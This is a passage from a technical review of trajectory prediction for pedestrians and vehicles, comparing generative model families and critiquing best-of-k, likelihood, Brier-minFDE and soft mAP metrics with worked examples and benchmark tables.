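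A model needs many samples to reliably include rare futures. If it correctly gives a future a probability of 1 percent, 8 independent samples include that future 8 percent of the time, 64 samples 47 percent, and 1,024 samples almost always. Clustering the samples down to six can still remove it.

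## Do other generative models cover the possible futures better?

In principle, other generative models can cover the possible futures better. Variational autoencoders, normalising flows, diffusion models, flow matching and token-based models can all learn roughly how often each future happens, which models trained with the k-variety loss usually don't. The advantage is much less clear in published tests. The different types of model often score within a few centimetres of each other, and several of the strongest recent models also train on the closest of several predictions, as with the k-variety loss.

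### Variational autoencoders

The decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder turns a random code *z* into a trajectory, much as a GAN's generator does. During training, a recognition network supplies codes based on the recorded future, so the decoder can learn to produce left-hand paths from some codes and right-hand paths from others.

DESIRE (2017) draws many trajectories this way, then ranks and refines them. According to Finet and colleagues, it also introduced the minADE score. Trajectron++ (2020) uses a layered design that separates broad intentions from the details of motion. AgentFormer (2021) infers codes for everyone in the scene together, so its predictions are joint.

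Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, trained a variational model for whole traffic scenes with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(\hat y_{n,t},\,y_{n,t}\big)+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The first term averages the error over *N* road users and *T* time steps, where ℓ is a distance that grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. The distribution *q* comes from the recognition network, and the prior *p* comes from a second network that receives only the past and the map. The second term keeps the two distributions similar because the codes come from the prior at test time. The model draws one code, and the loss counts its full error rather than taking a minimum over several samples.

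The weight β determines how much information the code can carry about the recorded future. In the lamp post example, a decoder that ignores the code has an expected distance of 1 metre. Encoding the side removes this error but adds at least 0.69β to the loss, because identifying one of two equally likely sides takes log 2, or 0.69, units of information. With β above about 1.4, ignoring the code gives a lower loss, and the predictions lose their variety. With a very small β, codes drawn from the prior may be ones that the decoder never received in training, and can produce unrealistic paths.

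### Winner-takes-all and variational training compared

Konstantinidis and colleagues built all their models from the same predictor, SIMPL, which uses a winner-takes-all loss and forecasts each road user separately. One version combined these forecasts into scenes, choosing the combinations with the highest product of probabilities. Three others applied a winner-takes-all loss to whole scenes, with increasingly elaborate decoders. The last two were variational, with different values of β. Each model predicted six scenes for every case in the Argoverse 2 test set.

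| Model | Final error | Average error | Miss rate | Collision rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate forecasts, combined | 2.46 m | 0.98 m | 23.9% | 0.94% | 32 ms |
| scene-level winner-takes-all | 2.52 m | 1.03 m | 26.6% | 0.93% | 16 ms |
| the same, one decoder per scene | 2.32 m | 0.95 m | 25.6% | 0.91% | 17 ms |
| the same, plus a transformer | 2.20 m | 0.90 m | 24.5% | 0.85% | 20 ms |
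| variational, β = 0.05 | 2.06 m | 0.86 m | 25.2% | 1.65% | 23 ms |
| variational, β = 0.5 | 2.09 m | 0.87 m | 24.1% | 1.21% | 23 ms |

The variational model with the smaller β had a final error 6 percent lower than the best winner-takes-all model, but its collision rate was almost twice as high. The variational models trained for 80 passes through the data instead of 50 because they had not converged. All the accuracy and collision figures are only for the predicted scene closest to the recording, so they don't measure whether the other five are plausible.

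In one example, a vehicle has to give way to another and then turns left. None of the six scenes from the winner-takes-all model with the transformer includes this left turn. In one of them both vehicles suddenly drive backwards, and in another they stop abruptly. With β = 0.05, the variational model has the first vehicle give way in every scene and then turn left, go straight on or keep waiting. With β = 0.5, its six scenes are plausible but nearly identical.

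This fits what the two losses reward, but the evidence is a single scene judged by eye. Nobody counted how often the models predicted vehicles driving backwards. The variational models did worse on collisions in the best scene, the only measure of realism that covers the whole test set.

### Does the prior limit diversity?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGMA*, argue that the prior is the main bottleneck in pedestrian prediction. They split a model's error into two parts. The prior error, $\epsilon_{\text{prior}}$, comes from drawing codes with the wrong probabilities, and the sampler error, $\epsilon_{\text{sample}}$, comes from decoding them wrongly. If *p* is the true distribution of futures and *q* the predicted one, then

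$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,q(y\mid x)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(\epsilon_{\text{prior}}-\epsilon_{\text{sample}}\big)^2$$

The total difference between the distributions is the sum of the two parts, so its size is at least the gap between their sizes. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the divergence is at least half the square of that total size.

Suppose a decoder turns the codes "left" and "right" into perfect paths, but the prior draws "right" 90 percent of the time instead of 50. The prior error is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the sampler error is zero. The bound is 0.32, and the actual divergence is 0.51.

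However, the bound is zero when the two errors are equal, so it doesn't rule out a decoder that makes up for a poor prior. It also doesn't show that a simple normal prior must limit diversity, since a decoder could turn negative codes into left-hand paths and positive codes into right-hand ones. The paper's second result, a minimum for the sampler error, is unsound because its proof uses Pinsker's inequality in the wrong direction, and the supposed minimum can grow without limit although the error can never exceed 2.

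The AGMA model clusters the complete trajectories in each training batch. It then combines these clusters into a mixture of 1,000 Gaussian distributions, which serves as its prior, and the observed past determines the weight of each distribution. The decoder is deliberately simple so that good results would reflect the prior. On ETH/UCY, the best of AGMA's 20 predictions had an average error of 0.18 metres, against 0.19 metres for the best earlier model in the comparison.

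AGMA's own training minimises the error of the closest of *N* predictions, both for the clusters and for the final prior. Of the three removals tested, removing this term for the final prior hurt accuracy most, raising the average error from 0.18 to 0.22 metres. The main results are all best-of-20 scores, which don't measure how well the predicted distribution matches the real one. Li and colleagues take the steady fall in error as samples increase from one to 20 as evidence that the prior has not collapsed, but extra samples from almost any spread-out distribution would reduce the error. They acknowledge that the model may fail when a person's past movement doesn't show whether they will give way or cross.

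### Normalising flows

A normalising flow turns noise into a trajectory through invertible steps. Running the steps backwards from a recorded trajectory *y* gives the noise *z* that would have produced it, and hence an exact density:

$$\log q(y\mid x)=\log \mathcal N(z)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much the transformation stretches the space around *z*. Training usually maximises this log-density for the recorded trajectories. A model that misses a mode gives some real futures almost no probability, so it receives a very large penalty. Adding a few impossible paths brings only a small penalty, because it only slightly lowers the probability of the real ones.

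R2P2, a vehicle predictor that Rhinehart and colleagues published in 2018, therefore uses a two-sided cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[\log q(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim q}\big[\log \tilde p(\hat y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term penalises the model for failing to cover recorded futures, and the second penalises it for generating trajectories that are unlikely under $\tilde p$, a separately learned approximation of the true density.

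Suppose a model in the lamp post example sends 1 percent of its predictions into the post and divides the rest equally between the sides. Compared with a perfect model, the first term rises by only 0.01. If $\tilde p$ gives the post a probability of 0.0001, the second term rises by 0.09 with β = 1. The second term helps only if $\tilde p$ is accurate. If $\tilde p$ leaves out a rare but real manoeuvre, the second term trains the model to leave it out too.

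Finet and colleagues describe flows as fast and stable to train, but less expressive than diffusion models for futures with many modes or rare behaviour. Like a single GAN generator, a flow that continuously transforms one normal distribution can't completely separate two modes. The pedestrian predictor MGF (2024) addresses this by starting from a mixture of Gaussians obtained by clustering the training data.

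### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from trajectories. MID (2022), an early diffusion predictor for pedestrians, uses the standard objective:

$$y_s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\varepsilon\qquad\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E_{y,\varepsilon,s}\Big[\big\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(y_s,s,x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Training mixes a recorded trajectory *y* with normally distributed noise ε. The factor $\bar\alpha_s$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level *s* rises, so the last levels contain almost only noise. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise from the mixture, the noise level and the observed past. To predict, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, often in about 100 steps.

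Flow matching uses straight lines between noise and data, as *FlowATC* (2026), a paper on aircraft trajectories, explains in its comparison of the two methods. With *s* now running from 0 for noise to 1 for data, the network $v_\theta$ learns the velocity along each line:

$$y_s=(1-s)\,\varepsilon+s\,y\qquad\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E_{y,\varepsilon,s}\Big[\big\lVert v_\theta(y_s,s,x)-(y-\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

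Both losses are squared errors, which elsewhere lead to a path into the lamp post. They don't here because the partly noisy trajectory already contains a hint about the side. With flow matching, the best estimate of the final position, given a noisy position $y_s$, is

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{s\,y_s}{(1-s)^2}\right)$$

At *s* = 0 the estimate is 0, the position of the post. At *s* = 0.5, a noisy position 0.3 metres to the right moves the estimate to 0.54, and at *s* = 0.8, a noisy position 0.5 metres to the right moves it to practically 1. Small random differences at the start thus grow into a choice between left and right.

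This also explains why the methods need several steps. If the ideal flow-matching model went from noise to data in one step, every predicted path would run into the post.

*MoFlow* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diffusion model with 100 steps took 796 milliseconds to predict one basketball scene, which is too slow for most driving. Flow matching can be quicker. *TrajFlow* (2026), a model for generating GPS tracks, was tested with both methods, and the diffusion version took over 30 times as long and was slightly less accurate.

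### How the closest-prediction rule returns

MoFlow's main model outputs 20 predictions instead of one from each noisy input. Fu and colleagues train it with the winner-takes-all loss of the vehicle predictors, using squared distance. They give the network a noisy version of the recorded future as an extra input.

Most of the variety seems to come from the separate outputs rather than the noise. All 20 outputs share the same noise, and a learned label distinguishes them. When Fu and colleagues removed these labels, the average error of the best prediction over four seconds rose from 0.71 to 1.83 metres. Keeping the labels but giving each output its own noise also raised the error, to 1.36 metres.

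The model still needs 100 steps, so Fu and colleagues trained a faster student to imitate it. This process, called distillation, works as follows:

1. The slow model produces a set of 20 trajectories for an observed scene.
2. The student draws *m* noise vectors and turns each into a complete set of 20 in one step.
3. Training measures the distance from each student set to the slow model's set, matching every trajectory to its nearest counterpart in the other set.
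4. Only the closest student set contributes to the loss.

Step 4 uses the k-variety loss again, but it compares whole sets of trajectories with the slow model's output instead of single trajectories with the recording. The loss is safer here than in Social GAN because the matching runs in both directions, so every trajectory in the best-matching set affects the loss, including any that lie far from all the slow model's predictions. The other sets are still not penalized.

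With *m* = 20 the student was as accurate as the slow model on the basketball data, and with *m* = 5 its average error was 0.78 metres instead of 0.71. Students trained with a GAN loss had much larger errors, 1.71 and 1.78 metres.

| Model | Network evaluations | Time per scene | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diffusion | 100 | 796 ms | 0.93 m | 1.20 m |
| LED, a shortened diffusion model | 6 | 22 ms | 0.81 m | 1.10 m |
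| MoFlow | 100 | 33 ms | 0.71 m | 0.87 m |
| MoFlow's student | 1 | 0.7 ms | 0.71 m | 0.87 m |

The same combination works for vehicles. In another *TrajFlow* paper, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use flow matching to predict 64 trajectories at once, remove near-duplicates, and train on the closest one that remains. One sampling step gave the same accuracy as ten. A plain flow-matching model would average the modes in one step, so this suggests that the different futures come from the 64 outputs rather than the gradual removal of noise.

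*Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (2026) applies the idea behind the k-variety loss to image generation. The network predicts several velocities from different random codes, and only the most accurate one contributes to the loss.

### Motion as a sequence of tokens

Token-based models such as MotionLM draw one movement after another from a fixed list, as a language model draws words. If $a_t$ is the movement at step *t*, the probability of a whole future is

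$$p(a_1,\dots,a_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},x)$$

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded future. At the lamp post, the model can give first steps to the left and right a probability of one half each. Later steps depend on the first step drawn, so the path continues on the same side. Predicting the middle does not lower the loss, because the loss measures probability instead of distance.

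Finet and colleagues note that generating one step after another makes prediction slower and lets errors build up. During training, the model predicts each step from recorded movements, but at test time it predicts from its own earlier steps, so a small mistake can lead to a situation that the training data don't contain. The fixed list also limits precision. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) avoids the list by using a small diffusion model to generate each step, but it predicts general motion in videos, not traffic.

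### Results on the same data

Yan and colleagues compare several kinds of vehicle predictor on Waymo's test of interacting pairs, where each model predicts six joint futures. AMP is a token-based model, while MTR++ and BeTop are winner-takes-all models. A higher mean average precision (mAP) is better.

| Model | minADE₆ | minFDE₆ | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR++ | 0.88 m | 1.95 m | 41.4% | 0.233 |
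| AMP | 0.91 m | 2.04 m | 42.1% | 0.229 |
| TrajFlow | 0.94 m | 2.15 m | 41.8% | 0.253 |
| BeTop | 0.97 m | 2.27 m | 43.6% | 0.241 |

No family of models leads on every score. TrajFlow had all the best scores on the test of separate predictions, but its final error was only 0.1 millimetres lower than BeTop's, and BeTop's was lower on the validation data. TrajFlow has a clearer advantage in mAP. Part of that advantage comes from an extra loss that trains the model to rank its predictions by accuracy, since removing that loss lowered mAP from 0.370 to 0.360 in a smaller experiment. A winner-takes-all model could use the same ranking loss without flow matching.

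On ETH/UCY, AGMA's comparison includes a diffusion model (SingularTrajectory), a normalising flow (MGF) and MoFlow, all with an average best-of-20 error of 0.21 metres. Two variational models, NMRF (2025) and Trajectron++ (2020), have errors of 0.19 and 0.37 metres. The model family therefore matters less here than the rest of the design. The small differences are uncertain because papers use two versions of the dataset.

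More recently, *IMR* (2026) reports first place on the Argoverse 2 benchmark for joint prediction with a weighted regression loss.

These rankings are weak evidence of coverage, because best-of-k scores can penalise a model that samples futures at the correct rates. If 10 percent of cars turn at a junction, a model that samples turns at that rate will include no turns in six independent predictions 53 percent of the time. A winner-takes-all model can use one of its six outputs for turning and cover both directions every time. A model with correct probabilities should repeat common futures, although Fu and colleagues criticise diffusion models because their independent samples often overlap.

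More spread doesn't necessarily mean better coverage, either. On the basketball data, LED scored 15.7 on a measure of spread, compared with 6.4 for the diffusion model it was meant to speed up, 5.9 for MoFlow and 5.8 for MoFlow's student. But in the examples that Fu and colleagues examined, some of LED's paths went in implausible directions and broke the rules of the game.

The families differ more clearly in the probabilities they provide and in the work needed for each prediction:

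| Family | Probabilities | Work for k predictions |
|---|---|---|
| winner-takes-all | a learned score for each output | one pass for all k |
| variational | frequencies among samples | one decoder pass for each |
| normalising flow | exact density of any trajectory | one pass through the flow for each |
| diffusion, plain flow matching | frequencies among samples; densities are expensive | several to about 100 passes for each |
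| flow matching with k outputs | a learned score for each output | one to about 100 passes for all k |
| token-based | exact probability of each token sequence | one pass per time step for each |

A manoeuvre such as a left turn can follow countless slightly different paths, so even an exact probability for one trajectory doesn't give the probability of the manoeuvre. A planner would have to add up the probabilities of all the left-turn paths, or draw many samples and count the left turns. The accuracy of either result depends on how well the model has learned the distribution.

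There is little direct evidence on how well generative models cover the possible futures in traffic. *AutoWorld* (2026), a traffic simulator, comes close to testing this by comparing 32 simulated futures with the routes available to the self-driving car on the map. The futures include different turns and lane changes, but the comparison is visual, and the paper leaves better coverage of complex routes over longer periods to future work.

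## Does a good best-of-k score show good coverage?

A good best-of-k score shows only that one of the k predictions is usually close to the recorded future. It does not show good coverage, because the other predictions can be implausible and the set can lack a rare mode with little effect on the score.

### What the score favours

The table gives the expected best-of-k error in metres for three models that draw their predictions at random. It uses the junction where 90 percent of cars go straight on and 10 percent turn, and assumes the two trajectories are 10 metres apart.

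| Share of predictions that turn | Best of 1 | Best of 3 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10%, the true rate | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 47% | 4.76 | 1.08 | 0.00 |

With 20 predictions, the model that predicts turns almost five times too often scores 12 centimetres better than the correct one. Training with the k-variety loss at k = 20 also leads a model to predict turns 47 percent of the time, because the loss and the score are the same quantity here. The score therefore favours models trained on that loss.

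Twelve centimetres is a large difference on ETH/UCY. Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Social-Implicit* that the leading models there often differ by one centimetre in average error, which annotation errors or lucky sampling could explain.

With fewer predictions, a model can score better by leaving a mode out. Suppose 99 percent of cars go straight, with end points spread evenly along 40 metres of road. The other 1 percent turn and end about 20 metres from the nearest straight prediction, spread over 10 metres. If a model places all six of its predictions on the straight road, its expected final error is 1.85 metres. Moving one of them to the turn raises the error to about 2.0 metres, because the remaining five are spaced further apart along the straight road. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes this effect in vehicle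 prediction, where models can achieve a better minFDE by putting many similar trajectories into the main mode.

### A predictor that learns nothing

Kothari and Alahi designed a predictor by hand to test the best-of-20 score. It generates 20 paths from a pedestrian's last observed velocity by combining five directions (straight ahead and 25 or 50 degrees to either side) with four speeds (25, 75, 100 and 125 percent of the current speed). For somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second, the paths end 1.7, 5.0, 6.7 or 8.4 metres from the last observed position. The predictor is not trained and uses no information about other people.

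The table compares it with STGAT, a trained network that models interactions between pedestrians and also uses a closest-prediction loss. Each pair of errors lists ADE and FDE in metres.

| Scene | Best of 20: handmade | Best of 20: STGAT | Best of 3: handmade | Best of 3: STGAT | Collisions: handmade | Collisions: STGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 1.1 / 2.2 | 0.9 / 1.8 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
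| HOTEL | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.4 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| UNIV | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 15.7% | 13.9% |
| ZARA1 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| ZARA2 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 7.5% | 6.9% |

None of the four trained models had a lower best-of-20 error than the handmade predictor in ETH, HOTEL or UNIV. Kothari and Alahi therefore recommend scoring only three predictions. With best-of-3 scoring, STGAT has a lower error than the handmade predictor in four scenes, mostly by a small margin, but the handmade predictor is still clearly better in HOTEL.

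This result also depends on which three predictions are counted. In HOTEL and ZARA2, a single line straight ahead at the current speed had lower errors than the handmade predictor's best of three. That line is one of the predictor's 20 paths, so the three counted evidently did not always include it.

Kothari and Alahi take the collision rates as further evidence that the handmade predictor is poor. Its average of 7.3 percent is much higher than the 2.8 percent of their own model, SGANv2. But the handmade predictor had fewer collisions than Social-STGCNN, another trained network, in all five scenes, and fewer than a trained transformer in four.

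### Walking straight on

An even simpler predictor had already done well on the same data. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) predicted each pedestrian's path by repeating their last displacement 12 times. With one prediction, this constant-velocity model had an average error of 0.39 metres on ETH/UCY, compared with 0.44 metres for RED and 0.45 metres for SR-LSTM, the best neural networks in the comparison.

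To compare straight-line prediction with GANs, Schöller and colleagues made 20 predictions by turning the line through random angles with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. The best of these had an average error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for an improved version of Social GAN and 0.54 for SoPhie. Social GAN was more accurate in three of the five scenes, but much less accurate in ETH and HOTEL. The comparisons with SoPhie and SR-LSTM are less certain because they copied those figures from the original papers, and their own test included trajectories with as few as two future positions, which are easier to predict.

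They then examined why the networks did no better:

- **Direction.** Most people in HOTEL walk up or down the image, while most people in the other scenes walk across it. A simple network trained on the other scenes had an average error of 1.59 metres in HOTEL. Using relative instead of absolute positions reduced this to 0.45 metres, and randomly rotating the training trajectories reduced it further to 0.30.
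- **History.** With only the last displacement as input, the same network had an average error of 0.41 metres over all five scenes. With the full history, the error was 0.42.
- **Other people.** Adding the true future positions of the 12 nearest people didn't help. The average error was 0.44 metres with them and 0.42 without.

The last result suggests that interactions have little effect on average error in these scenes, but the network may also have failed to use the information. In one example, it predicted a path into people who were standing still, although its input included their exact future positions.

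A low error on ETH/UCY is therefore possible without predicting how people respond to each other. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods With Respect to Autonomous Driving* later also found constant velocity a good approximation in most cases, but concluded that common pedestrian behaviour requires additional features. For vehicles on a road network, however, constant velocity gave large errors on the Waymo data.

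### The case for best-of-k scores

Best-of-k scores remain popular because each scene has only one recorded future, and the scores don't penalise a model for also predicting a turn that easily could have happened but didn't. *FlowATC* makes this argument for aircraft, which may turn left or right, fly on or enter a holding pattern after the same observed path.

The paper reports the best of 1, 5 and 20 predictions because a model with good coverage should need fewer samples to get close to the actual trajectory. Finet and colleagues describe a related score that combines the errors for all values of k into the area under a curve. This avoids relying on one arbitrary k, but every point on the curve still depends only on the closest prediction.

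*Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) uses best-of-k errors partly because two of the competing models output a fixed number of trajectories rather than a probability distribution.

For these reasons, a high error is a bad sign. If even the best of 20 predictions is often far from the recording, the model is missing futures that people choose. A low average error is weaker evidence of good coverage, because each mode counts only in proportion to its frequency. If 1 percent of cars make a turn that ends 10 metres from the nearest prediction, missing that turn adds only 0.1 metres to the average final error.

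Measuring coverage directly requires several known futures for each scene, as in the Forking Paths data. Researchers can then calculate recall, the share of known futures that the predictions include, and precision, the share of predictions that match a known future. Weng and colleagues note that ordinary recordings don't allow this.

### Likelihood

Another way to use all the predictions is to estimate a probability density from them. Kernel density estimation places a small bump, usually a normal distribution, on every sampled position and adds them up. The score is the logarithm of the density at the recorded position. Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting this score alongside the best-of-k error.

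Likelihood penalises both excessive spread and missing modes. At the junction with two exact outcomes, the average log-probability is −0.33 for the model that predicts a turn at the true rate, −0.65 for the one that predicts a turn 47 percent of the time, and minus infinity for the one that never predicts a turn.

Weng and colleagues object that a model's likelihood score doesn't improve when it predicts plausible modes that are absent from the recording. This is true in a single scene, where a model scores best by putting all its probability on the recorded future. Averaged over many similar scenes, however, a model scores best by giving each future a probability equal to its true frequency.

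The choice of bump is a more serious difficulty. Mohamed and colleagues found that its shape can change how models compare when there are few samples. Its width can also change which model scores higher. At the lamp post, suppose one model sends half its samples to each side and another sends them all into the post. If the bumps are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the density at the recorded position is 0.40 for the correct model and 0.11 for the other. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the densities are 0.23 and 0.24, so the model that sends every sample into the post scores slightly higher.

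Thiede and Brahma score each time step separately, as they do in their density correction. A model whose paths jump from one side of the post to the other could therefore score as well as one with continuous paths.

Mohamed and colleagues instead fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the samples. They measure how many standard deviations the recorded position is from the mixture's mean, using the widths of the individual distributions. Since very wide predictions make this distance small, they also measure the overall spread and prefer models with low values for both.

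This can go wrong when the modes are far apart. A correct prediction at the lamp post has paths on both sides, so their mean is at the post. If the samples on each side have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a recorded position 1 metre from the post is 10 standard deviations from the mean. For a broad cloud centred on the post with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the same position is only 1 standard deviation away, although the overall spread is almost the same. The broad cloud therefore scores better, even though many of its paths hit the post.

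### Scores that use predicted probabilities

Argoverse 2 uses the Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty of (1 − *p*)² to the final error of the closest prediction, where *p* is that prediction's probability. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) also gives a version that averages this score over the road users in a scene.

The added term penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. But it never exceeds 1, equivalent to one metre of error, and it depends only on the probability of the closest prediction. The true probabilities therefore don't always give the best score. Suppose three futures occur 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and the model predicts each trajectory perfectly. The average penalty is 0.324 with the true probabilities but 0.300 with probabilities of 67, 33 and 0 percent, so the model scores better if it gives the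 rarest future no probability.

Waymo uses soft mean average precision (soft mAP), which groups road users by the shape of their recorded path, such as straight, left turn or U-turn, and ranks all the predictions in each group by confidence. A prediction is correct if it ends within a set distance of the recorded end point. When several predictions for one road user are correct, soft mAP counts the most confident and ignores the others. Incorrect predictions lower the score most when they rank above correct ones.

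Averaging over the groups gives U-turns as much weight as driving straight on, so a model cannot score well by predicting only common paths. But a sensible prediction of a left turn still counts as an error if the car went straight. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model could halve every confidence without changing its score.

### Collisions, whole scenes and the road

Some errors, such as two predicted pedestrians occupying the same place at the same time, are recognisable without knowing what actually happened. A collision rate can therefore be used to check every prediction.

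Weng and colleagues count a collision when two predicted paths come within 0.2 metres. They calculate the collision rate both for all the samples and for the sampled scene closest to the recording. The second rate is usually lower because recorded pedestrians seldom collide. Waymo calculates its overlap rate from only the most confident prediction.

Collision rates can reveal problems that distance errors miss. On the real recordings in TrajNet++, PECNet had slightly lower best-of-3 errors than SGANv2, but its predictions had collisions in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent for SGANv2. A low collision rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model can also avoid collisions by predicting that people stop too soon, as one version of SGANv2 did, or by predicting the same safe path 20 times.

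The off-road rate is the share of predictions that leave the drivable area. Like the collision rate, it can check all the predictions. It needs an accurate map, and it doesn't detect a car in the wrong lane or six identical paths along the road.

Scene-level minimum errors detect a different problem, where predictions are accurate for each road user but not all in the same predicted scene. They still ignore every predicted scene except the one closest to what happened. Even in that scene, a small distance error can hide a mistake about which car goes first, as *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) illustrates.

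### What the main benchmarks rank by in 2026

The main score on Argoverse 2 is the Brier-minFDE. Papers such as *IMR* compare joint-prediction models by the scene-level version of this score. Waymo ranks both separate and joint predictions by soft mAP, averaged over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds, with the miss rate as a secondary score. Waymo is not holding formal competitions in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but its leaderboards remain open. Pedestrian papers still commonly report best-of-20 errors on ETH/UCY.

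The choice of score can greatly change a model's rank. Knoche and colleagues trained one model to predict a distribution and then selected six trajectories from it in two ways. The first minimises the expected distance to the closest end point. The second repeatedly adds the end point most likely to count as a new correct prediction under Waymo's rules. The table gives the results on the Waymo test set.

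| Selection | minFDE₆ | Miss rate | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest expected distance | 1.03 m | 12.0% | 0.165 |
| most likely correct predictions | 1.33 m | 9.0% | 0.502 |

Each selection had the best result in the paper's comparison on either minFDE or soft mAP, and the worst on the other.

Another test shows how much a model can gain from training on the scoring rule. A winner-takes-all model had a final error of 1.05 metres when scored on its own six trajectories, and a model trained on likelihood had 1.22. When Knoche and colleagues instead selected six end points from each model's distribution to minimise the expected distance, the errors were 1.08 and 1.02 metres. The likelihood-trained model had learned the more useful distribution but scored worse on the usual test. These results cover only the Waymo data, and early experiments on Argoverse 2 suggested that this kind of likelihood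 training may overfit there.

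## Why is rare behaviour still missed?

Predictors miss rare behaviour mainly because they have few examples to learn it from and can use few predictions to cover it. With ideal training and unlimited recordings of the same situation, the k-variety loss should make unlikely futures too common among the predictions, but real training is far from these conditions.

### Few examples and few predictions

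If 1 percent of cars in similar scenes turn, they supply about 1 percent of the training updates. A loss based on plain distance pulls the closest prediction towards the recorded path equally strongly whether it is 10 centimetres or 10 metres away, so large errors on turning cars don't make up for how few of them there are. Squared distance pulls harder on large errors. The other 99 percent of updates change the same weights and can undo what the model learned from the turning cars. A behaviour that is absent from the data supplies no updates, whatever the loss.

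*Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026), a paper on navigation learned from internet videos, points out that rare patterns also add little to a model's average error. Training therefore gains little by improving them. Suppose a rare pattern makes up 1 percent of cases and has an error of 5 metres, while everything else has an error of 0.5 metres. Halving the error on the rare pattern lowers the average by 2.5 centimetres. Reducing the error on the common cases by 2.5 centimetres has almost the same effect and is probably much easier.

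The number of predictions also limits which behaviour is covered, because the possible outcomes multiply when several road users interact. If either car in each of three pairs could go first, there are eight possible outcomes, so six predicted joint scenes can't cover them all.

Random sampling makes this worse. Even if a model's probabilities are exactly right, the chance that *k* independent samples include a future with probability *p* is

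$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a behaviour has a probability of 1 percent, the chance that at least one sample includes it is 18 percent with 20 samples and 6 percent with six. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 299 samples, or 2,995 if the behaviour has a probability of 0.1 percent. Sampling rare futures more often than they occur, or reserving a fixed output for them, reduces the number of samples needed, but only if the model has learned the behaviour.

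### Which car goes first

Hugenholtz and colleagues tested whether predictors leave out possible outcomes when two vehicles' paths cross. Their modes are the two orders in which the vehicles can pass. To identify the order, they follow the direction $\theta_i$ of the line from car B to car A at each time step *i* and add up its changes:

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_i(\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i)$$

Suppose A drives north and B drives east, both starting 20 metres before the point where their paths cross. If A passes first and is 10 metres beyond the crossing when B is 10 metres short of it, the line between them has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. If B passes first by the same margin, the line turns 90 degrees clockwise. The sign of the angle therefore shows which one passed first, even if the prediction is metres away from the recording.

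Hugenholtz and colleagues then find out which orders are still possible by simulating both cars on their recorded paths and changing only their speeds. In one simulation A accelerates and B brakes, and in the other the roles are reversed. Both cars stay within limits for comfortable driving. An order is feasible if its simulation ends without a collision. Once only one order is feasible, the outcome is settled, so the test uses only the time steps before that point, going back up to six seconds. Mode collapse here means that a feasible order appears in none of the model's predictions.

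Most pairs of vehicles never get in each other's way. The test includes only pairs that start on separate paths and reach a shared stretch within six seconds of each other. Of 16,756 pairs in nuScenes, 351 qualify, and 41 of them are in the validation data used for testing.

The table gives results for six-second forecasts as shares of time steps. AgentFormer, the variational model that predicts whole scenes, outputs five scenes at a time. The oracle is an artificial comparison model that receives the cars' real future paths but not their speeds. It combines accelerating, braking and steady driving, discards combinations with collisions, and keeps the five with the highest average speed.

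| Model | Top prediction has the true order | Some prediction has the true order | A feasible order is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% |
| constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% |
| oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% |

Extending each car's current motion gave the right order more often than AgentFormer's top prediction did. In most of these encounters, the cars' speeds and positions evidently already show which car will go first. AgentFormer's other four predicted scenes raised its coverage of the true order to 89.3 percent.

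The 69.8 percent counts every order that is physically possible, however unlikely. As the cars get closer, one order usually becomes much more probable, so leaving out the other may do little harm. The 10.7 percent of time steps in which AgentFormer missed the order that actually followed are more worrying. For two of the 41 pairs, it still had the wrong order in all five scenes at the last moment when both orders were feasible.

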